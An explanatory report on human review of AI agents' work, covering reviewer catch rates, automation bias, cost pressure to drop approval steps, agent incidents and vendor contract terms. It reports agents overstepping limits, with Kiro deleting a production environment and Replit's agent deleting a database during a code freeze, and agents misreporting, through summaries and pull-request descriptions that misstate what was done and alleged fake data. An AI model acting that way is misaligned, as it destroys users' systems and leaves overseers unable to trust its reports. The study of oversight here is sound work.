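Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. At 10.8 minutes per item, the reviewer with a six-hour day could check 33 items instead of 72. Some of the extra time probably went into fixing the defect, so giving reviewers more time may help less than these averages suggest.

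In 65 of the 71 cases, participants went beyond the required checks, but often only by rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to review its own work. In 35 cases they produced evidence that could reveal the defect, but in five of those they didn't see what it meant. In one task, the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them from a customer's bill. Testing a canceled charge would not reveal the defect, but testing a charge with an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero.

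The catch rate ranged from 8% on the hardest task to 75% on the billing task. A company therefore needs a separate catch rate for each kind of error, because an average could hide a kind that its reviewers almost never catch.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and discount evidence against it. Researchers studied it long before language models. For example, in 2003 Dzindolet and colleagues examined how trust affects reliance on automation.

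The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed suggestions labeled as coming from an AI system. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort, and when they viewed AI more favorably. If staff can approve a refund with one click but must explain a rejection in writing, the company is encouraging them to approve.

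In *HANSEL* (2026), people who checked a web agent's answers submitted the right answer in 89% of trials when the agent was right and 61% when it was wrong. A tool that showed them the evidence behind the agent's answer raised the 61% to 68%, but the overall improvement in accuracy was not statistically significant. The comparison also doesn't show how many questions people would have got right without the agent.

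An agent's good record may make its errors more persuasive. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), a helpful track record made an AI adviser more convincing but did not do the same for human advisers.

Automation bias may be weaker among people doing their own jobs. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of it in nine studies and none in four others. All four tested experts on tasks from their own field, while many of the nine used online workers with little at stake. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) reports that cadets at the US Military Academy also followed wrong AI advice less often than the general public (3.9% against 9.0%). Companies can therefore expect experienced claims handlers to do better than paid volunteers if the handlers have enough time.

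### Rare errors

People miss more errors when errors are rare, partly because they get used to answering "no problem". Wolfe and colleagues documented this in visual search in 2005, and other researchers have found it in radiology and airport baggage screening.

*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analyzed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous cells in images of blood. When 10% of the images showed such a cell, the students missed 51% of those cells, even though they knew the 10% figure in advance. The result doesn't carry over directly to employees reviewing an agent's work, but an agent that gets 2% of its cases wrong gives its reviewers even fewer errors to find.

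Adding reviewers doesn't necessarily catch more errors. If each reviewer misses more than half of the errors, a majority vote will usually miss them too, and in this experiment a vote among seven students did slightly worse than one student alone. A company could stop an item whenever any one of three reviewers objects. If each reviewer misses 51% of errors and their misses are unrelated, the three would catch 1 − 0.51³ ≈ 87% of errors. The true figure would probably be lower, because reviewers tend to miss the same errors. They would also reject more correct work under this rule.

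*Looks Fine to Me* offers tentative evidence that people's attention to AI output fades quickly after a visible failure. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had failed visibly, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the failure and the defect. The second figure comes from only six people, and the researchers call the result suggestive.

### Lost knowledge of the work

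Lisanne Bainbridge described the "ironies of automation" in 1983. After a machine takes over the routine work, people still have to step in when it fails, but they lose the practice they need to do so.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, beginners resolved 17% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%. The groups were small, with six beginners and seven advanced programmers. The study compares people with different skills, so it doesn't show that anyone lost skill by using agents. But the figures suggest that an experienced programmer who declined to a beginner's level would miss many more defects.

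### Summaries written by the agent

A reviewer short of time may read only the agent's own summary. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared such summaries with logs of the agents' actions. The summaries mentioned about one action in 11, and this share was no different in sessions that later needed human correction, so a short summary doesn't indicate that a session needs correcting.

The one-in-11 figure partly reflects the counting method, which matched each statement to at most one action, so a truthful sentence such as "I edited five files" would count as covering only one edit. Summaries should also leave out trivial steps. More worryingly, the summaries increasingly resembled the agent's original plan as its actions departed from that plan. A developer who reads the plan and then the summary could find that they match even though the agent did something different.

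Outright false summaries seem less common. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna and colleagues, 2026) found descriptions that clearly didn't match the code in 406 of 23,247 pull requests (1.7%). The most common problem was a description of changes the agent hadn't made. Developers accepted 28% of these pull requests, compared with 80% of the others, so they may have noticed many of the mismatches. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) also found that agents' descriptions generally fit their code.

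An explanation can also persuade people without helping them check the AI's answer. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave 125 high school graduates science and math problems that were too hard for most of them to solve. Each participant saw eight AI answers, half of them wrong, and earned a bonus for judging them correctly. The figures for wrong answers below are calculated from the paper's reported precision and recall.

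| What participants saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 61% | 53% |
| An argument for the answer | 75% | 58% |
| A summary of the model's reasoning | 65% | 52% |
| The model's full reasoning | 76% | 55% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that one-sided explanations make people accept answers whether or not they are right, but the table supports a more cautious claim. Arguments for the answer raised acceptance of right answers by 14 percentage points and of wrong answers by only five, which could be due to chance in groups of 25 people. Arguments on both sides look most useful because only they clearly lowered acceptance of wrong answers in this sample, though that difference could also be due to chance.

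Explanations may help more when people can follow the reasoning. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered questions from a law school admission test with help from an AI system. Those who saw its explanations corrected more of its wrong answers than any other group, but only 47.5%.

Reviewers can still have trouble when they get the full log instead of a summary. Across three user studies, *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found that people missed errors in lists of an agent's steps and felt overwhelmed when the lists were long.

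### Shortcuts that experienced developers take

Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed their 17 developers in July and August 2025 and published the results in June 2026. Twelve used agents daily, and 13 had at least seven years of programming experience. The developers rarely watched an agent work and relied mainly on reviewing the result.

Many developers treated the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it would do, so they checked the plan instead of the code. They also relied on passing tests, skimmed the agent's output and explanations for anything odd, and trusted the agent in areas they didn't know. One developer reviewed every line of a feature, thought the lines "looked legit", and released it, though he had not known the programming language a month earlier.

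Full reviews took a lot of time because developers had to recheck the code after each correction in case the agent had changed something else. Some reviewed much more strictly when the stakes were higher, and one read and approved every line of code for a larger system. The sample is too small and too concentrated at Microsoft to show how common each shortcut is. But the developers were experienced users at well-resourced companies, so less experienced staff may well rely on shortcuts more.

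### Whether oversight makes people worse at it

In August 2026, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argued in the position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer". The paper reports no new experiment. Its evidence includes the developer interviews, which Passi also worked on.

They argue that a reviewer approves so many requests that she stops reading them closely, and that she gets less practice at the underlying work because the agent does it. As the agent improves, she has fewer reasons to step in, so she is least prepared when a serious error occurs. If the agent's developer treats approvals as a sign of success and trains the agent to get more of them, the agent may also learn to produce confident, easily skimmed summaries that make careful review even less likely.

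Oversight can also improve with practice. In *Looks Fine to Me*, the catch rate rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after participants had seen how their first solutions performed. Participants who often delegated work to agents did no worse than the rest, which suggests that using agents hadn't damaged their judgment. But 36 people are too few to rule out a moderate effect, and a single session can't reveal a decline over years. Reviewers at work may also never learn what they missed.

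Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi respond to the objection that people will adapt by arguing that agents are changing too fast for adaptation alone to work. Their evidence makes a gradual decline plausible but doesn't show that it is inevitable. They recommend breaks, rotation between tasks and regular work without AI, so they assume that a company can prevent some of the damage.

### How a company can measure its own review

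A company can't judge its review from the approval rate. If the agent's error rate is e and the reviewer's catch rate is d, she approves a share of 1 − e × d, ignoring any correct items she rejects. Very different situations can produce the same 97%:

| Agent's error rate | Reviewer's catch rate | Items approved per 1,000 | Errors approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 100% | 970 | 0 |
| 6% | 50% | 970 | 30 |
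| 30% | 10% | 970 | 270 |

A company can tell these cases apart by planting errors in the reviewer's work, as long as it removes any she misses before they take effect. If it plants two among her 72 items each day, it will have 100 results after 50 working days, enough to estimate her catch rate to within about 10 percentage points. The planted errors have to resemble the agent's real ones, or the estimate will be misleading.

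Planting errors can also change how people review. In a field experiment with 290 people, Epping and colleagues mixed images with known answers into the work and told participants whether they had judged those correctly. When the share of known images showing a cancerous cell was half rather than a fifth, people missed fewer cancerous cells in the other images but raised more false alarms. A company may welcome this effect, but its reviewers may catch fewer errors once it stops planting them.

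Another method is a blind second review, in which two people check the same items without seeing each other's decisions. Suppose one finds 30 errors, the other finds 24, and 12 are the same. The first reviewer found 12 of the 24 errors that the second found, which suggests she catches about half of all errors. The estimated total is then 30 × 24 / 12 = 60, of which the two together found 42.

This calculation assumes that all errors are equally hard to find. Suppose there are 100 errors, and each reviewer catches 75% of the easy half and 8% of the hard half, as on the easiest and hardest tasks in *Looks Fine to Me*. Each reviewer finds about 42 errors, but because they mostly find the same easy ones, the calculation gives a total of only about 61 and a catch rate of 68%. Planted errors avoid this problem if they include some that are hard to find.

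The log usually already contains the override rate, which is the share of items a reviewer rejects or changes, and the time she spends per item, so these are easier to collect. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi suggest watching for overrides that decline over time, or review times that don't increase as the agent's work becomes more complex. Fewer overrides could also mean that the agent has improved, so a company should follow up a decline by testing the reviewer with planted errors. Very short review times are more conclusive, because nobody can study a patient's file in 1.2 seconds, the average for Cigna's batch denials. A long review, however, doesn't prove that the reviewer looked at the right things.

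Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi also warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance. If a company uses the results to rate its staff, reviewers may reject more items to look careful.

Companies seem to publish few of these measures. Even Anthropic's planted-command test measured hired testers, not employees reviewing their own company's work.

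## Why companies drop approval steps, and what fails afterwards

All companies know how much they spend on reviewers, but few measure the errors those reviewers catch. An agent saves a company money mainly by doing work that employees would otherwise do. Reviewing the agent's output takes employees' time, so each check reduces the saving.

### How review uses up the saving

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose that the online shop receives 10,000 refund requests a month. An employee who earns $30 an hour takes six minutes to settle one, which costs $3. The agent costs 50 cents per request. Checking its work on a request takes an employee five minutes, or $2.50, because she has to open the order, read the customer's message and compare them with the payment. The agent gets 2% of requests wrong, and reviewers catch half of the errors in the work they check before any money is sent.

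| Arrangement | Monthly cost | Saving | Agent errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees settle every request | $30,000 | None | None |
| Agent, with every request reviewed | $30,000 | None | 100 |
| Agent, with a random 10% reviewed | $7,500 | $22,500 | 190 |
| Agent, with no review | $5,000 | $25,000 | 200 |

Full review removes the whole saving. Reviewing a 10% sample keeps 90% of the saving but stops 10 errors instead of 100. If each error costs the shop $40, the 90 extra errors cost $3,600, far less than the $22,500 saved, so the shop is right to drop full review. At $2,000 per error, the extra errors cost $180,000, and the shop should keep full review.

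Let m be the cost of doing one case by hand, a the agent's cost, c the share of cases reviewed and r the cost of one review. The saving per case is then

m − a − c × r.

As agents get cheaper, the cost of review stays about the same because it is mostly wages. If a person checks every request, review makes up 83% of the shop's costs when the agent costs 50 cents per request and 96% when it costs 10 cents. Review also becomes the main delay. If the agent takes 30 seconds and the reviewer takes five minutes, review accounts for over 90% of the working time, and a request that arrives in the evening may wait until morning.

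The incentive to drop approval steps is weaker when checking takes much less time than doing the work by hand. TechSpot's *Amazon engineers say AI has turned coding into an assembly line* reports chief executive Andy Jassy's claim that an AI assistant cut the average time to upgrade an application from 50 developer-days to a few hours. Amazon could spend a full developer-day reviewing each upgrade and use only 2% of the original time. But the review would then take longer than the upgrade, which gives a manager with a deadline a reason to shorten it.

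The saving is also easier to see than the damage. The shop's wage bill falls in the first month, while the extra errors may turn up later, in another department's budget or among customers who never complain.

### Pressure on managers

Managers have reason to see review as an obstacle. Help Net Security's *Your employees are already using AI tools you never approved* reports on a 2026 survey by OneTrust, which sells governance software. 96% of respondents said governance, risk or review requirements had slowed, paused or complicated at least one AI project, most often one involving agents. A third said employees had used unapproved AI tools because approved ones weren't available quickly enough. In OneTrust's *The 2025 AI-Ready Governance Report*, 70% of 1,250 IT decision-makers said their ability to govern AI was often at odds with the speed of AI projects. These answers mostly concern permission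 to start a project or use a tool, so they don't show that managers want fewer checks on each action an agent takes.

Boards and chief executives add pressure for results. Dataiku (2026), which sells an AI platform, reports that 72% of US chief executives say their boards are pressing for measurable results from AI, up from 61% in 2025. In July 2026, Harris Poll surveyed 685 chief information officers (CIOs) for Dataiku. According to the Polish magazine Wprost, 87% had heard from their chief executive that their job depended on AI results, and 72% expected budget cuts if there were no results by the end of the year. Five months earlier, CIO Dive had reported that a similar share, 71% of 600 CIOs, thought cuts or freezes were likely if they missed their targets by mid-2026.

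A board can want measurable results without wanting agents deployed before safeguards are ready, and many companies have held agents back despite the pressure. In a February survey by Dataiku (2026), 85% of CIOs said gaps in tracing or explaining AI decisions had delayed or stopped projects. In an earlier survey by Dataiku (2025), 52% of data leaders said they had delayed or blocked agents because they couldn't explain the agents' decisions.

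Data leaders in the 2025 survey were less strict about individual decisions. Only 19% always required an agent to "show its work" before approval. Dayanand reports in *AI agents run companies, but do data chiefs actually trust them?* that 72% would approve an agent's critical decision without being able to review the reasons for it. Later, the article describes the same 72% as not insisting on explanations, which is a weaker claim. Either way, many of these leaders would keep an approval step without the information needed to judge the decision.

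Performance measures can also discourage careful review. In *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*, a memo to Amazon's engineers, Terkowitz (2026) admits that the company has sometimes measured AI use, code changes and reviews because long-term results are hard to measure. He calls such metrics "deeply flawed" but expects them to continue to correlate with useful output for some time. If a company counts completed reviews, a developer who approves 20 changes without reading them scores higher than one who reviews three and finds a serious error in the last.

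*Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Amazon employees ran agents on meaningless tasks to climb an unofficial ranking of AI use. Amazon shut the ranking down in May. The article also cites Shopify's chief executive, Toby Lütke, who complained of "slop grenades", AI-generated emails and code that leave colleagues with more to review. Amazon's chief technology officer, Werner Vogels, told Fortune (2026) that the ability to review and check code matters more now that AI can write it.

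### Few named companies describe removing a check

Pressure to cut review is much better documented than actual cuts. Most of Illumio's respondents said they now let AI do something that once needed approval, but they answered anonymously. He and colleagues studied a software company that began approving some code changes automatically, but they don't name it. Anthropic has explained why it made an automatic reviewer the default in Claude Code, but that decision changed its customers' settings. A company has little to gain from announcing that it dropped a check to save wages, so the lack of announcements doesn't show that such cuts are rare.

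The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* relays a Financial Times account, based on four people familiar with the matter, of a 13-hour outage at AWS in December 2025. Engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, change a customer-facing system, and it chose to delete the system's environment and rebuild it. Kiro had the same permissions as the engineer using it, and the change went ahead without approval from a second person, which AWS would normally have required.

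Amazon blames "user error", specifically incorrect access settings. It says the outage affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers their spending, in one of Amazon's 39 regions, and that no customer contacted the company about it. Amazon also told the Financial Times that Kiro asks for authorization by default and that the engineer had broader permissions than expected. The two accounts are compatible because an engineer with excessive permissions can pass them on to an agent and skip the usual approval. Neither account says that anyone removed the approval step to save time or money.

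### Surveys of agent failures

Failure rates vary widely across the OneTrust and Dataiku surveys and those covered in three other articles. ITPro's *AI agents have a mind of their own* covers a survey of more than 380 security and technology professionals by Salt Labs, part of the security company Salt Security. Khaleej Times' *AI adoption outpaces governance as firms deploy autonomous agents* (2026) combines four surveys by Optro, whose business includes AI governance. IDM's *One in Five Firms Blind to Unsanctioned AI Agents* covers a survey of 750 business leaders by the data management company AvePoint.

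| Sponsor | What counts as a failure in the past year | Share reporting at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Dataiku (no period stated) | An agent broke company policy and harmed the business or its customers | 31% |
| OneTrust | An AI system or agent took an unapproved action | Nearly half |
| Salt Labs | An agent took, or may have taken, an action that nobody intended, expected or authorized | 49.8% |
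| Optro | An agent-related incident exposed data, disrupted operations or lost money | Almost two-thirds |
| AvePoint | A security breach involving AI agents | 88.4% |

The definitions explain only part of the range. Both Dataiku and Optro count failures that did harm, but Optro's figure is about twice as high. Optro surveyed audit, risk, compliance and security staff, who may hear of more incidents than CIOs or be more willing to report them. Results also vary by country. In Dataiku's survey, 53% of British CIOs reported a harmful breach, compared with 31% overall. All five sponsors sell products or services for managing AI, data or security, so high failure rates help their sales.

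Of the Salt Labs respondents with a confirmed or suspected incident, more than four in ten (about a fifth of everyone surveyed) said an agent had changed or deleted data, and over half reported an unauthorized transaction or call to an outside service.

None of these results shows that missing review caused the failures. The published questions don't establish whether anyone had to approve the action, or did. An "unapproved" action may have skipped an approval step, or the company may never have had one. In other cases, an employee may have clicked "approve" on a command that did something nobody intended.

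Companies that use agents more will have more incidents, however they review the work. Suppose an agent does something harmful in one of every 10,000 tasks. A company that runs 1,000 tasks a year with no review has about a 10% chance of at least one incident. A company that runs 50,000 tasks a year, reviews all of them and stops half of the harmful actions has a 92% chance. A survey of many such companies would find far more incidents at the ones that review everything.

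Companies also differ in how many incidents they notice. Only 12.5% of Salt Labs' respondents could consistently trace everything an agent did, from the first instruction to the outcome. The others may miss incidents, so better monitoring could raise the reported incident rate. Respondents' opinions of their own controls are also weak evidence of how well those controls work. In AvePoint's survey, 72% of those who felt "very confident" of preventing unauthorized AI access to data had experienced such an incident within the year.

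To connect failures with review, researchers would have to ask in a survey whether each harmful action was subject to a check and whether a reviewer saw it. They would also need the number of actions agents took with and without a check, to compare the rates of harmful actions.

### Replit's deleted database

Replit sells a service in which an AI agent writes and runs software at a user's request. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was running a 12-day test of it. The agent deleted his production database even though he had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software.

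Lemkin had also told the agent to "always show all proposed changes before implementing", according to SFist (2025). He was asking for prior approval, but his request was only an instruction to the model. Replit's software didn't require his approval before the deletion ran.

The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback couldn't restore the data. Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered it by hand and concluded that the agent had either made up its answer or lacked information about the recovery options. The Stack quotes a description of Replit's rollback feature that covers "any database changes", but that description refers to the development environment, and the lost data was in production. According to NDTV, Lemkin also accused the agent of hiding bugs with fake data and reports.

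The agent wrote that it had "panicked", and many headlines repeated this. A language model's explanation of its own behavior is weak evidence of the cause, especially when the agent had just given wrong advice about recovery. The better-established cause is that an agent doing development work had access that let it delete production data.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and promised Lemkin a refund. Tom's Hardware quotes him as saying Replit had started to separate development and production databases automatically "to prevent this categorically". The company also improved its rollback system and was developing a planning-only mode, in which users could discuss changes with the agent without risk to the live software.

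Lemkin had asked for an approval step that the software didn't enforce; he hadn't dropped one to save time. Replit's main remedy was an automatic restriction that protects the production database even if the user isn't watching. The restriction doesn't help when an agent has a legitimate reason to change production data but makes the wrong change. The planning-only mode gives the user more chance to review, but only before the agent starts work.

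### Senior sign-off at Amazon

In early March 2026, Amazon's retail website had four high-severity incidents in a week. During one, shoppers couldn't check out, see prices or open their accounts for about six hours. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible for the site's infrastructure, told staff in an email that the site's availability had "not been good recently".

The Financial Times reported that junior and mid-level engineers at Amazon would now need a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. According to Techzine's *Amazon calls engineers together after AI-related outages*, which relays the same account, an internal briefing described a trend of incidents with a "high blast radius", meaning that each fault affected a large part of the system. The briefing listed new uses of generative AI, for which safeguards were not yet fully established, among the contributing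 factors. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) adds that someone deleted a reference to "GenAI-assisted changes" from the document before the meeting about the outages. The Financial Times had seen both versions.

Amazon disputes much of this, saying that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon attributes the damage to systems that let an engineer's mistake spread further than it should have. It also denies reports that it introduced new approval requirements for engineers who work with AI tools. *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Amazon specifically denied introducing a senior sign-off requirement for these engineers.

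Other internal documents suggest that Amazon did tighten its checks in some form. Treadwell wrote of "temporary safety practices" that would add "controlled friction" to changes in the most important parts of the retail site, according to NDTV, citing Business Insider. The practices covered about 335 systems that directly affect customers and, according to The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages*, would last 90 days while the company strengthened its longer-term safeguards. If they applied to every change in those systems, whether or not an engineer had used AI, Amazon could truthfully deny a new rule for users of AI tools. There is therefore fairly good evidence that Amazon added scrutiny of critical changes, but the evidence that it required a senior sign-off specific to AI remains disputed.

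Even if the Financial Times is right, the retail business's sign-off rule for AI-assisted work could well have been an additional check rather than a return to an older practice, since AWS normally required a second person's approval for changes like Kiro's.

According to Amazon, the engineer in the incident that involved AI could have rejected the tool's advice but acted on it. More review of the same kind might not have helped, because a second engineer could have trusted the same outdated wiki page. A reviewer who knew the page was outdated might have caught the mistake.

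Senior sign-off also requires senior engineers with time to review the work. Amazon cut 16,000 corporate jobs in January 2026, after about 14,000 in October. Several engineers told the Financial Times that the cuts left them dealing with more urgent incidents each day. Amazon disputes that the cuts caused more disruptions.

### Review or automatic controls

After failures, companies appear to add both human review and automatic controls. In OneTrust's 2026 survey, organizations that had experienced an AI incident most often responded with employee training, followed by formal review and approval processes and expanded monitoring or governance controls. The survey doesn't show whether these approval processes apply to an agent's individual actions or only to new AI projects.

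After the Kiro outage, AWS restored a human check by making peer review mandatory for access to production systems, along with other safeguards and staff training. The Stack points out that Amazon didn't specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access by an agent. If an engineer needs approval only once to get access and can then let an agent use it freely, the reviewer never sees a command that deletes a system.

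Automatic controls save more money as the number of cases grows. In the invented shop, reviewing every refund costs $25,000 a month. A developer who earns $60 an hour could spend two days making the refund tool reject any call without an amount, which would cost about $960 once. This would prevent that error in every future refund, but people would still have to look for errors that no rule covers.

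Many companies haven't yet built automatic controls. Only 17.5% of Salt Labs' respondents could automatically stop an agent that behaved unexpectedly in production, and most of the others would have to step in by hand or take the application offline. In Optro's research, nearly 30% of organizations had never tested what would happen if an agent failed or escaped control. A company without automatic controls may bring back human approval after an incident because it can't introduce any other control immediately. It then pays for every review again, so it has the same reason as before to drop the step once the incident is forgotten.

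## What vendors advertise and what their contracts require

Companies that sell models and agents advertise how much work the agents can do alone, while their contracts determine who has to check that work and who pays for mistakes. OpenAI and Anthropic let customers decide how closely to review routine work such as refunds, and customers bear nearly all the losses. Both companies require human review for high-stakes decisions in areas such as credit, insurance and health.

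### What OpenAI and Anthropic advertise

On July 22, 2026, OpenAI (2026) launched Presence, a product for running voice and chat agents in customer service and internal work. OpenAI's main evidence came from its own English-language support line, where the agent "resolves 75% of inbound issues without human assistance". The company also claimed that changes suggested by Codex had cut handoffs to staff by 15 percentage points in 10 days. If that cut brought the handoff rate down to 25%, the rate had been 40% before the changes.

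OpenAI says the agent met or exceeded the benchmarks the company uses to grade human support staff. The announcement doesn't include the scores or the share of calls that someone checks afterward. The outside companies it names were at an earlier stage, with the Japanese technology company SoftBank testing the product and the bank BBVA exploring it.

OpenAI also sells agents for office work. Its *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (April 22, 2026) advertised shared agents that can "keep working even when you're not". On September 29, OpenAI launched Dots, always-on agents that pursue a user's goals across apps. Business Standard's *OpenAI takes on Meta with always-on Dots agent in enterprise AI push* reports that users can set rules for when a Dot must ask permission. Some actions, such as changing a password or permanently deleting data, always require the user's explicit consent.

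Anthropic made a similar promise to programmers when it introduced auto mode as an optional preview. The announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, says that under the old default, a developer couldn't start a large task and "walk away", because Claude kept asking for approval. It also warns that the automatic reviewer may allow some risky actions and recommends using auto mode in isolated environments.

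All of these claims are about whether a person has to act while the agent works. A company could resolve 75% of calls without staff and still have an employee audit a sample of them the next day. The advertising therefore doesn't show how much review the customer has agreed to do.

### Contract terms for routine work

OpenAI's services agreement for businesses makes the customer "solely responsible" for evaluating whether output is accurate and suitable, but the clause doesn't mention human review. The agreement is labeled v.050125, which probably means May 1, 2025. Some of its wording was still in force on August 19, 2026, according to *OpenAI Business Terms*, a page from ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to such documents.

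An earlier version, OpenAI's *Business Terms* (2023), required customers to evaluate output "including by utilizing human review as appropriate". OpenAI's terms for individual users, effective January 1, 2026, still include a similar phrase. Removing the phrase from the business agreement probably changed customers' legal duties very little, because "as appropriate" already let them decide when to use human review. But companies no longer get an explicit reminder that checking output may require a person.

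OpenAI has since added a more specific duty for agents. Its *Service terms* (2026), updated on November 13, require people who use Dots and related agentic features to provide oversight that suits the task and its possible consequences, including setting limits and "reviewing actions and communications". The terms don't specify how many actions users must review, or whether they must do so before the actions take effect. The clause seems to let users check only a sample of low-stakes actions, since reviewing every action of an agent that works all night would mean reading a full night's log the next morning.

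Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, as of November 23, 2026, leave the customer to judge "where human review is appropriate". They also require the customer to tell its users not to rely on Claude's factual statements without independently checking them. This is reasonable advice for an analyst who uses Claude for research, but it doesn't suit customer service. If a shop's agent tells a shopper how long she has to return a lamp, she would have to look up the return policy herself. The warning may not protect the shop either, since Air Canada made a similar argument and lost.

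### Contract terms for high-stakes decisions

In its usage policies of October 29, 2025, OpenAI banned the "automation of high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas without human review". The areas include credit, insurance, medicine, employment and housing, according to a copy published by Practice Source. In another version, OpenAI refers to high-stakes "actions" instead of decisions and includes transactions and submissions. This wording suits agents better, because an agent can harm someone through a step that nobody would call a decision, such as submitting a patient's treatment request to her insurer without the supporting test results.

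OpenAI has additional terms for some products. Users of ChatGPT for Healthcare must always verify its information and may not rely primarily or solely on its output to make decisions about a patient. Users of OpenAI's financial tools must review important information before relying on it and remain responsible for their decisions.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* requires a qualified person to "meaningfully review" an AI recommendation in any of 11 high-risk areas before a company acts on it. The reviewer needs training or experience in the field and the authority to change the recommendation. The company must also tell the affected person that it used AI. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy* lists the policy's effective date as November 12, 2026.

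Anthropic's previous rules were narrower. Its *Usage Policy Update* explained that the requirements for high-risk uses applied only when the model's output was "consumer-facing", not to dealings between businesses. An insurer could have argued that they didn't cover a system whose output only its own staff saw. The new policy applies to anyone who uses Claude to make a high-risk recommendation, so that argument no longer works.

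Anthropic doesn't require human review for some favorable decisions. Where the law allows it, an insurer may use Claude to pay a claim or approve doctor-ordered treatment without a person checking first. Partial approvals and reduced payments still need review. This resembles US state laws that let health insurers automate approvals but not denials. Loan approvals are not on Anthropic's list of exceptions, so a lender can't use Claude to approve loans without human review, although Upstart does this with its own models.

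| Document | Version | Routine work, such as a small refund | Decisions on credit, insurance or health |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, services agreement | v.050125 | Customer must evaluate accuracy, with no mention of human review | Customer must follow the usage policies |
| OpenAI, service terms | Nov. 13, 2026 | Agents need oversight that suits the task, including review of actions | Users of health and finance products must verify or review information |
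| OpenAI, usage policies | Oct. 29, 2025, and another version with different wording | Outside the ban on automation without human review | Human review required if the stakes are high |
| Anthropic, commercial terms | In force Nov. 23, 2026 | Customer decides where human review is appropriate | Customer must follow the usage policy |
| Anthropic, usage policy | Nov. 12, 2026 | Human review not required, but customer-facing agents must disclose that they are AI | A qualified person must review, except for some favorable decisions |

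### Who pays for a wrong refund

Suppose the online shop builds its refund agent on one of these companies' models, and the 5,000 faulty refunds described earlier cost it $200,000. The shop has paid the vendor $12,000 over the past 12 months.

If the shop asks the vendor for compensation, it will probably get nothing, because it agreed to evaluate the output itself and neither vendor promises accurate output. An incorrect refund therefore isn't, by itself, a breach of contract.

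Even if the shop could prove a breach, both contracts would generally limit the vendor's liability to what the shop paid over the previous 12 months, which is $12,000, or 6% of its loss. Both also generally exclude indirect losses, such as profit lost if customers stop trusting the shop. OpenAI makes an exception to both limits for gross negligence or willful misconduct. Anthropic lists no such exception, but its limits apply only as far as the law allows.

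The liability cap depends on how much the customer spends, not on how much harm the agent can do. Let f be the fee per request, e the share of requests the agent gets wrong and L the loss from each error. If all the errors get through, a year's fees cover a share of the year's losses equal to

f / (e × L).

If 2% of requests result in an error and each error costs the shop $40, the shop loses an average of 80 cents per request. With a fee of 10 cents per request, the cap would cover 12.5% of that loss even if the vendor were liable for every error. If each error cost $2,000, the cap would cover 0.25%.

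### Who pays for a wrongly denied claim

Suppose the insurer in the bicycle example uses Claude, which misreads the date of the theft and recommends denying the customer the $500 she is owed. The insurer denies the claim without anyone checking it.

The insurer still owes her the $500. She never signed its contract with Anthropic, so the liability cap doesn't limit what she can claim from the insurer. The insurer has also broken Anthropic's usage policy, and Anthropic may suspend its access to Claude. If she also sues Anthropic, the insurer must defend Anthropic and pay any damages a court awards, unless Anthropic's own misconduct or breach of contract caused the problem. The liability cap doesn't apply to this duty, so by skipping the review the insurer has taken on a potentially unlimited cost on top of her claim.

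If a claims handler reviews the denial and misses the error, the insurer has followed Anthropic's policy but still owes the $500. Under that policy, the qualified person "remains responsible" for whether the decision is accurate. Anthropic requires meaningful review but doesn't set a minimum time per case or catch rate. A handler with six seconds per claim could be responsible for errors she had no realistic chance of finding.

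Anthropic's policy may not cover every denial that starts with a model's mistake. It doesn't require review when a company applies a fixed rule and the model "exercises no judgment about the individual". Suppose Claude only copies the date from the police report, and ordinary software then denies every claim dated before the customer's coverage began. If Claude misreads the date and causes a denial, the insurer could still argue that the model made no judgment about the customer.

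The exception for favorable decisions has a similar weakness. If Claude reads the price as $400 instead of $600, the software subtracts the customer's $100 share and pays her $300. The insurer's records show a claim paid in full, which needs no review, but she is still owed $200. The insurer can't know that a payment is wholly favorable unless something has checked the amount.

OpenAI's services agreement places a broader duty on customers who build their own applications. They must cover OpenAI's costs from third-party claims related to those applications, even if they followed OpenAI's rules. If one of the shop's customers sued OpenAI over the refund agent, the shop would probably have to cover OpenAI's costs.

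### Whether the claims and the contracts conflict

OpenAI can reasonably argue that its contracts are consistent with its advertising. It tells Presence customers that they decide what the agent may do, when it needs approval and when a person takes over. A shop can choose light review for order tracking and require approval before large refunds. The contract requires the shop to evaluate the output, but for routine work the shop could do that by auditing a sample or running an automatic check.

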